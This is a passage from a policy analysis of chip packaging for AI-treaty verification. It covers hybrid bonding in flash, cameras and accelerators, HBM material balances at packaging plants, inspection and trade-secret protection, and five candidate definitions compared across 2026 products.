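Flash memory is the other mass-market use of hybrid bonding. The Chinese company YMTC makes its memory cells and control circuits on separate wafers and bonds them together, a design it calls Xtacking. TechInsights reports in *YMTC's Memory Developments Highlight China's Strong Position* that it found the fourth version in a retail solid-state drive, with 512 gigabits on a 40.44 mm² die. A 2-terabyte drive needs 32 of these dies, and a pair of bonded wafers has room for nearly 1,600.

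YMTC's wafer output is harder to establish, but it can be estimated cautiously from sales. China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026) reports first-quarter revenue of more than 20 billion yuan ($2.97 billion). Even if YMTC earned 50 US cents per gigabyte, a deliberately high assumption, it would have sold the equivalent of 93 million dies in three months. That would take about 20,000 bonded pairs of wafers a month, or more at a lower price. A treaty that covered all hybrid bonding would therefore require China to declare a large flash manufacturer because of chips that do no AI computing.

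Other memory makers are following. SK hynix's 375-layer flash is its first to use wafer bonding, and drives for data centers should enter mass production in the first half of 2027, according to StorageReview's *SK hynix at FMS 2026* (2026). TechInsights predicts in *The 4F² Breakthrough* (2026) that hybrid bonding will spread to ordinary DRAM as well. A rule that treats hybrid bonding as a mark of AI accelerators would already cover too many ordinary products in 2026, and it would cover many more by 2030.

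AMD brought die-to-wafer bonding to home computers. Its V-Cache processors have an extra die of SRAM on the processor die, which speeds up many games. TSMC joins the two dies with SoIC, its brand of 3D stacking. AMD also sells server processors with the same cache. There is no public count of either, but the dies are small, so a few wafers can yield many processors. If a processor die covers 70 mm², about 890 fit on a wafer, and 1,000 wafers a month would be enough for more than 10 million processors a year.

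Apple is a newer customer for hybrid bonding. TechInsights' *Apple M5 Pro Package Analysis* describes a teardown of a 14-inch MacBook Pro that found separate CPU and GPU dies attached to a silicon interposer with hybrid bonds instead of micro-bumps. Counterpoint Research's *Apple M5 Pro Chip Teardown Analysis* (2026) also found two working dies, along with two blank ones. The firms use different names for the process, SoIC-X and SoIC-mH, but both describe it as hybrid bonding. Sohail's *M5 Pro & M5 Max Feature Vertically Stacked Dies* reports that Apple corrected early coverage that said the dies were stacked vertically, and said they sit side by side.

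Counterpoint Research expects the M5 series to use 18.4 percent of all wafers for PC processors in 2026. That figure includes the basic M5, which is a single die, so the share with hybrid bonding is smaller. If an M5 Pro interposer covers 400 mm², a million M5 Pro chips would need about 7,300 interposer wafers.

A treaty that covered only chips with both hybrid bonding and a silicon interposer would exclude cameras and flash, but it would still cover the M5 Pro, a laptop chip, along with AMD's accelerators. Memory easily distinguishes the M5 Pro from the accelerators, since the laptop chip gets 307 gigabytes a second from ordinary LPDDR5X, less than a sixth of what one HBM4 stack delivers.

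### AMD's accelerators and TSMC's capacity

AMD's MI300 accelerators combine 3D stacking with 2.5D packaging. In the version Vardaman describes, three CPU dies and six accelerator dies sit on four larger dies that handle input and output. Hybrid bonds join the two levels, and the assembly sits on a silicon interposer. AMD puts the computing dies on top because they produce the most heat and need to be close to the cooler. The later MI325 uses the same method.

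These accelerators are a small part of the market. In Morgan Stanley's 2026 estimate, AMD accounts for 80,000 CoWoS wafers, excluding those for its server processors, or about 6 percent of demand from all customers. Even if all those wafers were used for accelerators with hybrid bonding, a rule based on hybrid bonding would miss most new accelerators worldwide, including Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The accelerators it did catch would already be covered by a rule about HBM.

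There is no public evidence that any accelerator in large-scale production in 2026 uses hybrid bonding without 2.5D packaging. The nearest precedent is Bow, a processor that the British company Graphcore launched in 2022. TSMC bonded a wafer of Bow processors to a wafer of capacitors that steadied their power supply, and the processors kept their working data in SRAM. Bow needed neither an interposer nor HBM, so such a design is possible, but Graphcore never sold it on a scale close to Nvidia's.

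Hybrid bonding should become a better sign of AI hardware as Nvidia adopts it. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra and Feynman Reportedly to Boost TSMC SoIC* (2026) cites supply-chain sources who expect demand from Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD to drive expansion from 2027. It describes Feynman, due in 2028, as the turning point for Nvidia.

Estimates of SoIC capacity have fallen. In March 2025 TrendForce relayed a figure of 4,000 to 5,000 wafers a month for 2024, with 10,000 expected in 2025 and a possible doubling in 2026. A year later, the plan for 2026 was 10,000 to 15,000, about a tenth of TSMC's expected CoWoS capacity at the end of that year. If their interposers covered 400 mm² each, five million M5 Pro and Max chips would use 20 to 30 percent of a year's output at the planned rate.

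Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a post on a small hardware blog, puts SoIC growth at 90 percent a year through 2027. At that rate, the 2026 plan would grow to 19,000 to 29,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027. The post also forecasts that Chiayi will become the largest SoIC site. TSMC is building a phone-chip packaging line there too, so naming the campus in a declaration would tell inspectors little about what it makes.

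Investors cited by TrendForce estimate that SoIC costs $6.8 billion to $7 billion per 10,000 wafers of capacity. TSMC's 2026 budget for packaging, testing, mask making and other items is between $6 billion and $12.8 billion. If the investors are right, a major expansion would be hard to hide in the company's accounts.

### HBM still uses solder

Manufacturers still use tiny solder bumps to join the dies in an HBM stack. The stack seems an obvious candidate for hybrid bonding because it contains up to 16 memory dies and a base die, but at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, an SK hynix executive said the company didn't expect the technique to be ready for HBM4E. James concluded that HBM5 would be the earliest generation to use it.

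A limit on height is pushing memory stacks toward hybrid bonding. Logic wafers are 775 µm thick, and a memory stack taller than the processor beside it would get in the way of the cooler. With 16 memory dies and a base die, each layer gets an average of 46 µm, including the gap for its solder. With 20 memory dies, the average falls to 37 µm. Hybrid bonding removes the gaps, so the dies can be thicker. It also carries heat better. Vardaman cites an SK hynix comparison of eight-die stacks in which thermal resistance was 22.8 percent lower with hybrid bonding than with micro-bumps and resin.

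But the industry can raise the height limit. JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, increased it from 720 to 775 µm for HBM4, and companies are discussing 825 to 900 µm for 20-die stacks. At 900 µm, each layer would get 43 µm, close to the figure for 16-die stacks today, and manufacturers could put off the switch to hybrid bonding again.

In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM* that the near-term case for hybrid bonding in HBM had weakened. In August, Chiang (2026) reported in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* that cost and process control could delay it until after HBM5 is introduced. Preparations continue on a small scale. James mentions industry reports that SK hynix ordered its first mass-production system in March, for about $15 million.

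Yield is a particular problem with so many layers. If 95 percent of the dies on each wafer were good, only 44 percent of the memory stacks made from 16 whole wafers would work. Micron therefore favors placing tested dies one by one, according to Vardaman.

If HBM5 does use hybrid bonding, most new accelerators will eventually contain hybrid-bonded memory, but the process still wouldn't be a good basis for deciding which packaging lines to declare. The memory maker would do the bonding and ship a finished stack, so a rule based on the process would send inspectors to the memory plant instead of the building where the accelerator is assembled.

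### Putting the memory on the processor

Hybrid bonding could have a larger effect if it let designers do without separate HBM stacks. In today's accelerators, data leaves the memory through a limited number of wires at the bottom of the stack, and the circuits that drive those wires take up tens of square millimeters. A memory die bonded on top of the processor can instead connect across its whole face.

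Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator*, give a density of 110,000 connections per square millimeter at a spacing of 3 µm. Shorter connections also use less energy. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) cites 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit, 77 to 83 percent less than HBM. At 2.5 terabytes a second, moving data would therefore take 13 to 18 W, compared with nearly 80 W for HBM.

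Samsung's long-term plan along these lines, called zHBM, would place four memory stacks directly on a processor and remove the interposer between them. Reports of the expected benefit differ. TrendForce relays Samsung's claim of 70 percent higher power efficiency and 230 percent more bandwidth than HBM4E, or 3.3 times as much bandwidth. Financial News (2026) reports 2.3 times the speed of HBM4E and a 70 percent cut in memory power compared with HBM5. A 70 percent gain in efficiency would cut energy per bit by only 41 percent, so the two power claims are also quite different. Samsung has not yet sold a product that could show which figures are right.

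Hybrid bonding also appeals to China because the country has trouble obtaining HBM. Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has proposed bonding 14 nm logic to 18 nm DRAM. TrendForce presents this as a response to American export restrictions and quotes Wei describing a "fully home-grown supply chain". According to Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs*, Wei suggested that such a chip could perform 120 trillion operations a second on about 60 W. He didn't specify the precision. If the figure is for 16-bit numbers, the chip would have a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,920, and a little over eight of them would match an H100's TPP. Together they would use about 500 W, compared with the H100's 700 W.

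Tom's Hardware calls the proposal strictly hypothetical and sees no evidence that China could build it. That is fair for the complete accelerator, but parts of the idea have existed for years. A speech quoted by Semiconductor Digest describes a 2022 research chip from Alibaba's research academy and Tsinghua Unigroup that stacked 25 nm DRAM on 55 nm logic. Its memory bandwidth reached 1.38 terabytes a second, more than that of an HBM3E stack. The chip was designed for recommendation systems, which need much less computing power than large language models.

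Capacity has improved since then. Li and colleagues, whose team includes engineers at the memory company Xi'an UniIC and the chip startup Houmo AI, report that their industry partners consider stacks of four DRAM layers mature. They put the resulting capacity at 80 GB or more, as much as an H100 has. However, their accelerator for running language models is a design, not a product on sale.

Heat is the main technical objection to stacking DRAM on a processor. DRAM has to stay at a lower temperature than a processor can tolerate, and the stack blocks the processor's path to the cooler. In *DeepStack* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), many of the modelled designs with the highest bandwidth exceeded the study's 85 °C limit during sustained work. Adding layers for capacity made the problem worse. A designer can slow the processor down to stay within the limit, but then needs more chips for the same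 work.

China might also solve its HBM shortage by making its own. Notebookcheck reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun trial production of HBM3E, though yields are still negligible. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production* describes a possible partnership that would combine CXMT's knowledge of DRAM with YMTC's of bonding. If the partnership succeeds, Chinese designers will have less reason to accept the heat problems of stacked memory. Skills from consumer flash production can therefore also help a country make AI hardware.

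A treaty that covered only processors with HBM beside them would miss Wei's chip, because its memory sits on top of the processor and need not follow the HBM standard. Negotiators could instead limit the total bandwidth of all DRAM in the package, wherever it is. The limit of 1,000 gigabytes a second suggested above for fan-out packages would cover Alibaba's research chip and leave out the M5 Pro. The wording has to specify DRAM, because a limit on "memory" in general would also cover gaming processors with AMD's stacked cache, which Tom's Hardware puts at 2.5 terabytes a second.

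### A narrower category or a watch list?

Negotiators could try to keep hybrid bonding in the definition by limiting it to die-to-wafer bonding of advanced logic. This would exclude camera sensors and flash memory, which make up nearly all the production the definition isn't meant to cover. The table compares this narrower rule with a test for HBM.

| Product | Bonding | Covered by the narrower rule | Covered by an HBM test |
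|---|---|---|---|
| Phone camera sensor | Wafer-to-wafer | no | no |
| YMTC flash memory | Wafer-to-wafer | no | no |
| AMD gaming processor with V-Cache | Die-to-wafer | yes | no |
| Apple M5 Pro | Die-to-wafer | yes | no |
| AMD MI300 | Die-to-wafer | yes | yes |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Micro-bumps | no | yes |
| Proposed processor with bonded DRAM | Either | only if die-to-wafer | probably not |

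The narrower rule misclassifies four of the seven if the proposed processor uses wafer-to-wafer bonding, and three if it doesn't. It would also cover some network equipment, because TSMC uses hybrid bonding to join the electronic and optical dies in its optical engines for switches. Sony has demonstrated die-to-wafer bonding for large camera sensors, so the type of bonding may eventually not even distinguish cameras from computers.

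The last row is the most serious problem. DRAM on logic is the only case in which hybrid bonding could reveal an accelerator that an HBM test misses, so it is the reason to include hybrid bonding in a treaty. But a company could make the two dies the same size and bond whole wafers, and a treaty that covered only die-to-wafer lines would then miss those chips.

Hybrid bonding therefore belongs on a watch list, at least until Nvidia's Feynman or a processor with bonded DRAM reaches volume production. States would report each plant that bonds advanced logic or DRAM, by either method, along with its monthly capacity and the kinds of wafer it joins. Plants that bond only sensors or flash would stay off the list. A plant would move to the full declaration once it accepted an order to bond DRAM to a processor in a package that would exceed the bandwidth limit.

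The trigger should not depend on how advanced the processor is. The US presumption about AI chips would cover Wei's 14 nm logic but not a planar 55 nm processor like Alibaba's. Hybrid bonding makes that gap more serious because it gives older logic the memory bandwidth it would otherwise lack.

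## Could an inspector tell one packaging line from another?

An inspector could usually work out which methods a packaging plant uses, because a few machines are used for only one method. Telling whether the plant makes AI accelerators is harder, since much the same equipment also packages phone, laptop and server processors. HBM is a better guide, because inspectors can count the stacks that enter a plant and compare them with the packages and scrap that leave.

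### What an inspector would have to see

If states declare plants by the packaging process they use, an inspector must identify the machines on a line and estimate how much they can produce, which is possible even when the line is idle. If states declare plants by what goes into the packages, the inspector must see finished packages, or the dies and memory used to make them, so the plant must be running or have records of past orders. If states rely on inspections at fabs, inspectors count dies and HBM stacks as they leave the fab, then visit the packaging plant to find out what happened to them.

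Proposals for AI agreements rarely go into this much detail. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include tracking chip production and three include inspecting chip fabs, but the comparison has no separate category for inspecting packaging plants. One of the three, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), suggests that inspectors visit chip plants to check how many chips they make and whether the chips follow any agreed hardware rules. Inspectors at a packaging plant would need to check the same two things about packages.

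### The machines on each kind of line

The table lists the main machines by packaging method. "Silicon bridge" covers both CoWoS-L and EMIB.

| Machine | Silicon interposer | Silicon bridge | Fan-out | Hybrid bonding | Shared or distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw, grinder, copper-plating tank | yes | yes | yes | yes | Shared by all four |
| Coater and oven for polymer wiring | sometimes | yes | yes | rarely | Shared by phone and accelerator lines |
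| Molding press | yes | CoWoS-L | yes | rarely | Shared by phone and accelerator lines |
| Deep etcher for through-silicon vias | yes | some bridges | rarely | often | Shared with HBM and camera-sensor plants |
| Lithography for wires of about 1 µm | yes | yes, for the bridge | rarely | yes | Shared with chip fabs |
| Precise bonder for micro-bumps | yes | yes | chip-last only | no | Absent from older phone lines, but shared with HBM and laptop-processor lines |
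| Machine that sets bridges into a substrate | no | EMIB | no | no | Distinctive of EMIB |
| Plasma chamber with a solder-free bonder | no | no | no | yes | Distinctive of hybrid bonding |

The machines distinctive to EMIB and hybrid bonding show which packaging method a line uses, but not whether it makes accelerators, because EMIB is also used in server processors and hybrid bonding in cameras. The micro-bump bonder comes closest to marking an accelerator line. Even knowing who made it wouldn't tell an inspector whether the line packages accelerators or memory, because both kinds of plant can buy from the same suppliers. *ASE expands globally as Hanmi Semiconductor targets CoWoS packaging demand* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Hanmi, a South Korean maker of HBM tools, is moving into equipment for advanced chip packaging.

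Fan-out equipment is also used for more than phones. According to TrendForce, ASE's fan-out method for joining processors and memory started with three or six redistribution layers and now uses up to 12. ASE says the method provides about 50 times the connection density of ordinary flip chip, or more than 200 times with a silicon bridge. The same machines build every layer, so an inspector would need to ask how many layers the line builds and how fine the wires are. Wang and Li, in *ASE accelerates panel-level packaging push with fully automated 310mm line by 2026*, describe Taiwanese packagers building fan-out lines for square panels partly to win AI orders.

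Trays and test sockets can reveal more than the large machines because each fits a particular package. A socket for a package 100 mm square does not fit a phone processor. But these parts show only what the plant is making at the time, while the bonders also indicate what it could make. Inspectors could therefore record every new bonder, which would also help them notice if a line that packages phone processors is being converted to other work.

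### One accelerator, two sites

Companies often divide CoWoS assembly into two steps. The chip-on-wafer step attaches the processor and HBM to the interposer, and the on-substrate step mounts the resulting module on the package substrate. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) relays Korean press reports that ASE, SPIL and Amkor have long done the on-substrate step under license from TSMC, which kept most of the chip-on-wafer work for itself. TSMC has now reportedly decided to send much more chip-on-wafer work to outside companies, which are ordering saws and bonders for it.

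ASE and SPIL are also building their own chip-on-wafer lines, with backing from customers such as AMD. In that arrangement, the customer buys processor wafers from TSMC and has them shipped directly to ASE or SPIL, which do all the packaging. TSMC would have no packaging records for those accelerators.

With EMIB, by contrast, one company can supply a substrate with the bridges already inside and another can attach the dies, so the substrate maker would never handle the HBM. TrendForce cites ASE's chief operating officer as saying that ASE could buy such substrates and do the assembly and final testing.

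A treaty could cover all these arrangements by requiring the site that first joins HBM to a processor to declare the accelerator. For CoWoS that is the chip-on-wafer site, and for EMIB it is the site that attaches the dies to the substrate. Later sites would report what they receive, ship and scrap, but would not declare any new production.

Suppose TSMC joins processors and HBM in 50,000 modules and sends them to ASE, which finishes 49,500 and scraps 500. If both companies declared production, the total would be 99,500. Under the rule, TSMC declares 50,000 and ASE accounts for each of them. An inspector could also compare the two companies' records, because the number TSMC ships should match the number ASE receives, apart from modules in transit. The same would apply to work that TSMC gives Amkor under their Arizona agreement.

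The on-substrate site still has to be on the list, even though its machines may look like those of an ordinary flip-chip plant. Otherwise inspectors would lose track of the modules between the first site and the data center.

### Balancing memory in against packages out

Nuclear inspectors check a plant's declared accounts with a material balance, which compares what went in with what came out and what is still there. A packaging plant could do the same with HBM:

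opening stock + stacks received = stacks in good packages + stacks in scrap + stacks returned + closing stock

A hypothetical plant starts 100,000 accelerators in a quarter, each with two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks. Its yield is 98 percent, and it returns nothing to its suppliers.

| | Processor dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Received | 200,000 | 800,000 |
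| In 98,000 good packages | 196,000 | 784,000 |
| In 2,000 failed packages | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Closing stock | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 0 |

The memory column is easier to check independently, because memory makers deliver finished, tested stacks and keep their own delivery records. Processor dies often arrive as whole wafers, so an inspector also needs test results to know how many dies on each wafer work. But an accelerator needs both parts, so agreement between the two columns is stronger evidence than either alone.

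The balance is much weaker if inspectors can't count the scrap and have to infer it from the plant's stated yield. In the example, 16,000 stacks didn't leave in good packages. If the true yield was 99 percent, the plant would have needed to start only about 98,990 packages to ship 98,000, and its failures would explain about 7,900 of those stacks. The other 8,100 would be enough for about 1,000 more accelerators. As a rough rule:

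accelerators in doubt = packages started × uncertainty in the yield

One percentage point of uncertainty in the yield of 100,000 packages leaves 1,000 accelerators in doubt, whether each has four stacks or twelve. A new process leaves more in doubt, because neither side knows its yield well. If a plant reported a yield of 90 percent and the true yield could be as high as 95 percent, the balance could not rule out 5,000 additional accelerators.

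Chance variation is a much smaller problem. If each of the 100,000 packages had an independent 2 percent chance of failing, the total would usually be within about 90 of the expected 2,000. Real failures come in batches, so the variation would be larger, but uncertainty about the true yield would probably still matter more.

Inspectors can avoid most of this uncertainty by requiring the plant to keep its scrap. A failed package still contains its eight HBM stacks. Michael Hung, an ASE executive, told Domino Theory that a packaging mistake can do irreversible damage costing hundreds to thousands of dollars per unit, so a plant has little reason to take failed packages apart. Inspectors can also count HBM stacks exactly, as they do nuclear fuel assemblies, whereas they have to estimate uranium powder by measurement. If the plant keeps all its scrap, inspectors don't need to know the yield,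 and the difference should be zero.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a broken or defective AI chip counts as working until the treaty's technical body has overseen its destruction and issued a certificate, and nobody may salvage parts without permission. This rule suits finished chips, but negotiators would need to extend it explicitly to half-finished modules and loose HBM stacks.

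Some failures don't affect the memory balance. TrendForce reports that Unimicron, a substrate maker working on EMIB, is aiming for an initial yield of only about 50 percent, but the bad substrates fail before anyone attaches HBM to them. The balance depends on the yield of the final assembly.

A balance at the end of each quarter would also let inspectors check whether a packager had done what it attested before production. If the plant gave each package a serial number, inspectors could track it after it left the plant. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that inspectors at data centers compare the chips and serial numbers they find with those the company reported. The same numbers could link a package to the plant that made it.

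### Missile plants and nuclear safeguards

Scher and colleagues cite the INF Treaty's inspections of missile plants as a precedent. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the inspections, the United States and the Soviet Union could each station up to 30 inspectors at one plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter and watch the exits, but they couldn't go inside.

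The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The second stages were 3.07 m and 2.87 m long, a difference of only 20 cm. American inspectors could measure a missile from an image taken through the railcar, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look inside. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* expressly allowed a missile with an "outwardly similar" stage, but let inspectors monitor the plant that assembled it.

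A packaging plant that makes both server processors and accelerators poses a similar problem. In the missile case, the parties accepted that a permitted product would look like a restricted one, and agreed on a physical difference that inspectors could measure without learning how the missile worked. Inspectors could use HBM in the same way to tell packages apart.

But packages, like wafers, are small enough to carry out in a carton, and the plant in the example ships nearly 1,100 a day. Inspectors would also be counting permitted products, whereas a single SS-20 leaving Votkinsk would have been a violation. The later START treaty is a better model for counting permitted products. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol* gives monitors the right to confirm the number and type of declared items leaving a plant, and to confirm that no others leave.

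Scher and colleagues also warn that chips are harder to monitor than missiles because their function and capabilities are difficult to judge from the outside. This is compatible with their view that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips, because an inspector can recognize HBM without knowing how fast the processor beside it is. Inspectors can therefore use the material balance to count the packages with HBM that a plant made, but they need a performance test or the designer's data to find out how powerful those packages are.

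Their other main precedent, nuclear safeguards, is closer to a material balance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. At a packaging plant, inspectors could put seals on the HBM store and the scrap containers, and cameras at the bonding step. The agency also publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easier to inspect. Many packaging plants are still under construction, so their owners could build in a single HBM store and a single scrap store at little cost.

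Most of the important plants are in Taiwan, which raises a diplomatic problem that nuclear inspectors have already faced. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities through an agreement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

The nuclear record also shows how much a balance can miss. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems. An earlier system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. A perfect balance at every declared packaging plant would not reveal a plant missing from the list. Inspectors would have to look for that plant in other records, such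 as those of HBM deliveries and bonder sales.

### Protecting trade secrets

Packaging plants hold their customers' secrets as well as their own. A list of customers and quantities would show rivals how many accelerators each company planned to sell. Analysts already publish estimates of each customer's CoWoS wafers, but exact figures for each product would be far more useful to a rival.

Inspectors don't need customers' names to account for a plant's HBM. The plant could give each product a code and report its HBM stacks per package and serial numbers. The host government could keep the names in a sealed file that inspectors would open only if they found a discrepancy they couldn't resolve.

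Yield is harder to protect, because anyone who knows how many stacks a plant used and how many good packages it shipped can calculate it. A customer could use the figure to negotiate a lower price, and a rival could use it to estimate costs. But inspectors could count every package after the HBM is attached, without asking which ones work. In the example, 100,000 packages with eight stacks each account for all 800,000 stacks, so inspectors can complete the count without learning the 98 percent yield. They could calculate the yield later from the number of failed packages the plant destroyed, but the plant could prevent this by first combining scrap from several products and quarters.

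The layout of a packaging plant's floor is sensitive because it reveals the order of the process steps and the number and make of the machines. The layout of a package is also sensitive because it can reveal an accelerator's design, including how many dies and memory stacks it has, months before launch. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends photographs with times and locations for data centers, but in a packaging plant such photographs would record both kinds of secret.

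Managed access is the usual compromise in arms control. The host covers or closes off sensitive areas, and has to satisfy inspectors' concerns by other means. In some INF inspections, for example, a host could show that a covered object wasn't a banned missile by lifting part of the cover, weighing the object or measuring it. At a packaging plant, the host and inspectors could agree on a fixed route through the HBM store, the bonding step, the scrap store and the shipping dock, with screens around everything else. Verifying a declaration by process would require more access, because inspectors would have to see the machines.

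X-ray images could confirm the number of HBM stacks after the plant has put a lid on the package, and they need not be sharp. A stack is about 10 mm across, so an image with 0.5 mm pixels would have about 20 pixels across each stack but couldn't show individual micro-bumps or wires. The inspectorate would first have to test the method on known packages, because some designs include blank pieces of silicon that might look like memory in a coarse image.

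Sampling would reduce the number of packages that inspectors had to handle. If a share *p* of the packages didn't match the declaration, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* would be:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 300 packages would give an inspector a 95 percent chance of finding a mismatch that affected 1 percent of packages. If the mismatch affected only 0.1 percent, the inspector would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling saves time but does little to protect secrecy, because all packages of one product have the same layout, so examining one in detail reveals as much as examining 300.

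The inspectors' nationality may matter as much as their method. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to be able to verify compliance independently, so Chinese inspectors might visit plants that package Nvidia's next accelerator, and American inspectors might visit plants that package Huawei's. For sensitive computing clusters, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Negotiators could extend this to packaging plants with a sealed X-ray counter that both sides have examined beforehand and that reports only the number of packages and HBM stacks.

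## Five possible definitions tried on products of 2026

A treaty's definition determines which packaging plants inspectors can visit at all. The five definitions below are illustrations for comparing the main options on the same fifteen products. No government or treaty draft has proposed them in this form, and some of the results rest on estimates. A plant would have to declare itself if it made packages with:

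1. any advanced packaging, meaning an interposer, a silicon bridge, fan-out or stacked dies
2. any interposer, silicon or organic, or any silicon bridge
3. a logic die and HBM together
4. a logic die and HBM together, and at least 30 billion logic transistors, the number in the American export rule
5. logic dies with a total area above 1,000 mm², however the plant joins them

The threshold in the fifth definition is slightly above the reticle limit of 858 mm², so a package with one ordinary die can never reach it.

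### The products

The first four products in the table are accelerators with HBM. AMD says its MI455X has 320 billion transistors. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* describes eight computing dies hybrid-bonded to two larger dies, which CoWoS-L connects to twelve HBM4 stacks. Nvidia's Rubin has two main dies and 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. SemiAnalysis also describes smaller dies in the Rubin package that handle links to other chips.

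Several makers don't publish transistor counts, and Apple appears to have stopped. It gave counts for the first three M3 chips (Apple, 2023) and the M3 Ultra (Apple, 2025), but none in its announcements of the M5 Pro and M5 Max in March (Apple, 2026) or the M5 Ultra in August (Apple, 2026).

Logic area is harder to find, so most of the areas below are estimates. Rubin's two main dies can cover at most 1,716 mm², twice the reticle limit. If they come close to that, Rubin has about 200 million transistors per square millimeter. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* reports, from chief executive Jensen Huang's keynote, that Nvidia's server processor Vera has 227 billion transistors. At Rubin's density, Vera would cover about 1,150 mm². Using Rubin's density is reasonable because both chips, according to Wallstreetcn, use TSMC's 3 nm wafers.

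Mujtaba's *AMD CEO Shows Off Worlds First 2nm Chips* reports that AMD's Venice server processor has eight computing dies and two input/output dies. Together, the ten dies would exceed 1,000 mm² if they averaged slightly more than 100 mm² each. That average is about the size of an iPhone processor. Notebookcheck relays an estimate of 98.6 mm² for the A19 Pro and a leak that puts the A20 Pro at roughly the same size.

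| Product | Package | Memory | Logic transistors | Logic area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | CoWoS-L | HBM4 | 336 billion | about 1,700 mm² (estimate) |
| AMD MI455X | CoWoS-L and hybrid bonding | HBM4 | 320 billion | unpublished, above 1,000 mm² |
| Google TPU, seventh generation | CoWoS-L | HBM | unpublished | unpublished |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2.5D | HBM | unpublished | unpublished, one main die |
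| Nvidia Groq 3 (LP30) | flip chip (assumed) | SRAM on the die | at least 24 billion (estimate) | unpublished, one die |
| Nvidia Vera | CoWoS-R | LPDDR5, outside the package | 227 billion | about 1,150 mm² (estimate) |
| AMD Venice | CoWoS-type | ordinary DRAM, outside the package | unpublished | probably above 1,000 mm² |
| Broadcom Tomahawk switch chip | CoWoS | SRAM on the die | unpublished | unpublished |
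| Apple A20 Pro | WMCM | LPDDR | unpublished | about 100 mm² (leak) |
| Apple M5 Pro | silicon interposer and hybrid bonding | LPDDR5X | unpublished (M3 Pro: 37 billion) | perhaps 400 mm² |
| Apple M5 Ultra | UltraFusion, four dies | LPDDR | unpublished (M3 Ultra: 184 billion) | probably above 1,000 mm² |
| Intel Panther Lake | Foveros | ordinary DRAM | unpublished | perhaps 250 mm² |
| AMD Ryzen 7 9800X3D | hybrid bonding | ordinary DRAM, plus stacked SRAM | below 30 billion | perhaps 250 mm² |
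| Nvidia RTX 5090 | flip chip | GDDR7 | 92.2 billion | 750 mm² |
| Sony phone camera sensor | hybrid bonding | usually none | unpublished | below 200 mm² (estimate) |

The RTX 5090's figures come from Nvidia's description of its gaming chips. The card counts as a non-AI product here, although some of these cards end up in servers.

### Which products each definition catches

| Product | 1. Advanced packaging | 2. Interposer or bridge | 3. Logic and HBM | 4. HBM and 30 billion | 5. Logic above 1,000 mm² |
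|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI accelerators** | | | | | |
| Nvidia Rubin | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AMD MI455X | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google TPU | yes | yes | yes | probably | probably |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | yes | yes | yes | probably | no |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Other products** | | | | | |
| Nvidia Vera | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AMD Venice | yes | yes | no | no | probably |
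| Broadcom Tomahawk | yes | yes | no | no | unclear |
| Apple A20 Pro | yes | arguable | no | no | no |
| Apple M5 Pro | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Apple M5 Ultra | yes | yes | no | no | probably |
| Intel Panther Lake | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| AMD Ryzen 7 9800X3D | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Sony camera sensor | yes | no | no | no | no |
| **Sorted correctly** | 5 of 15 | 7 or 8 | 14 | 14 | 9 or 10 |

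The presence of HBM accounts for nearly all of the definitions' ability to distinguish AI accelerators from ordinary products. The third definition misclassifies only the Groq chip, which every other definition also misses. Even the broadest definition doesn't cover an accelerator in an ordinary flip-chip package.

It is debatable whether the A20 Pro meets the second definition, because the wiring in its new package, which TechSpot identifies as WMCM, might count as an organic interposer.

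Apple's Ultra chips are a clearer case. Apple says that an "embedded silicon interposer" connects the two halves of the M3 Ultra. TechInsights' *Apple M3 ULTRA SoC Advanced Packaging Analysis* (2025) identifies the method as InFO-LSI, TSMC's fan-out packaging with a silicon bridge. The second definition covers the chip under either name, but a rule that named only interposers or only bridges would invite a dispute over whether it covered the chip.

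### Why transistor counts sort badly

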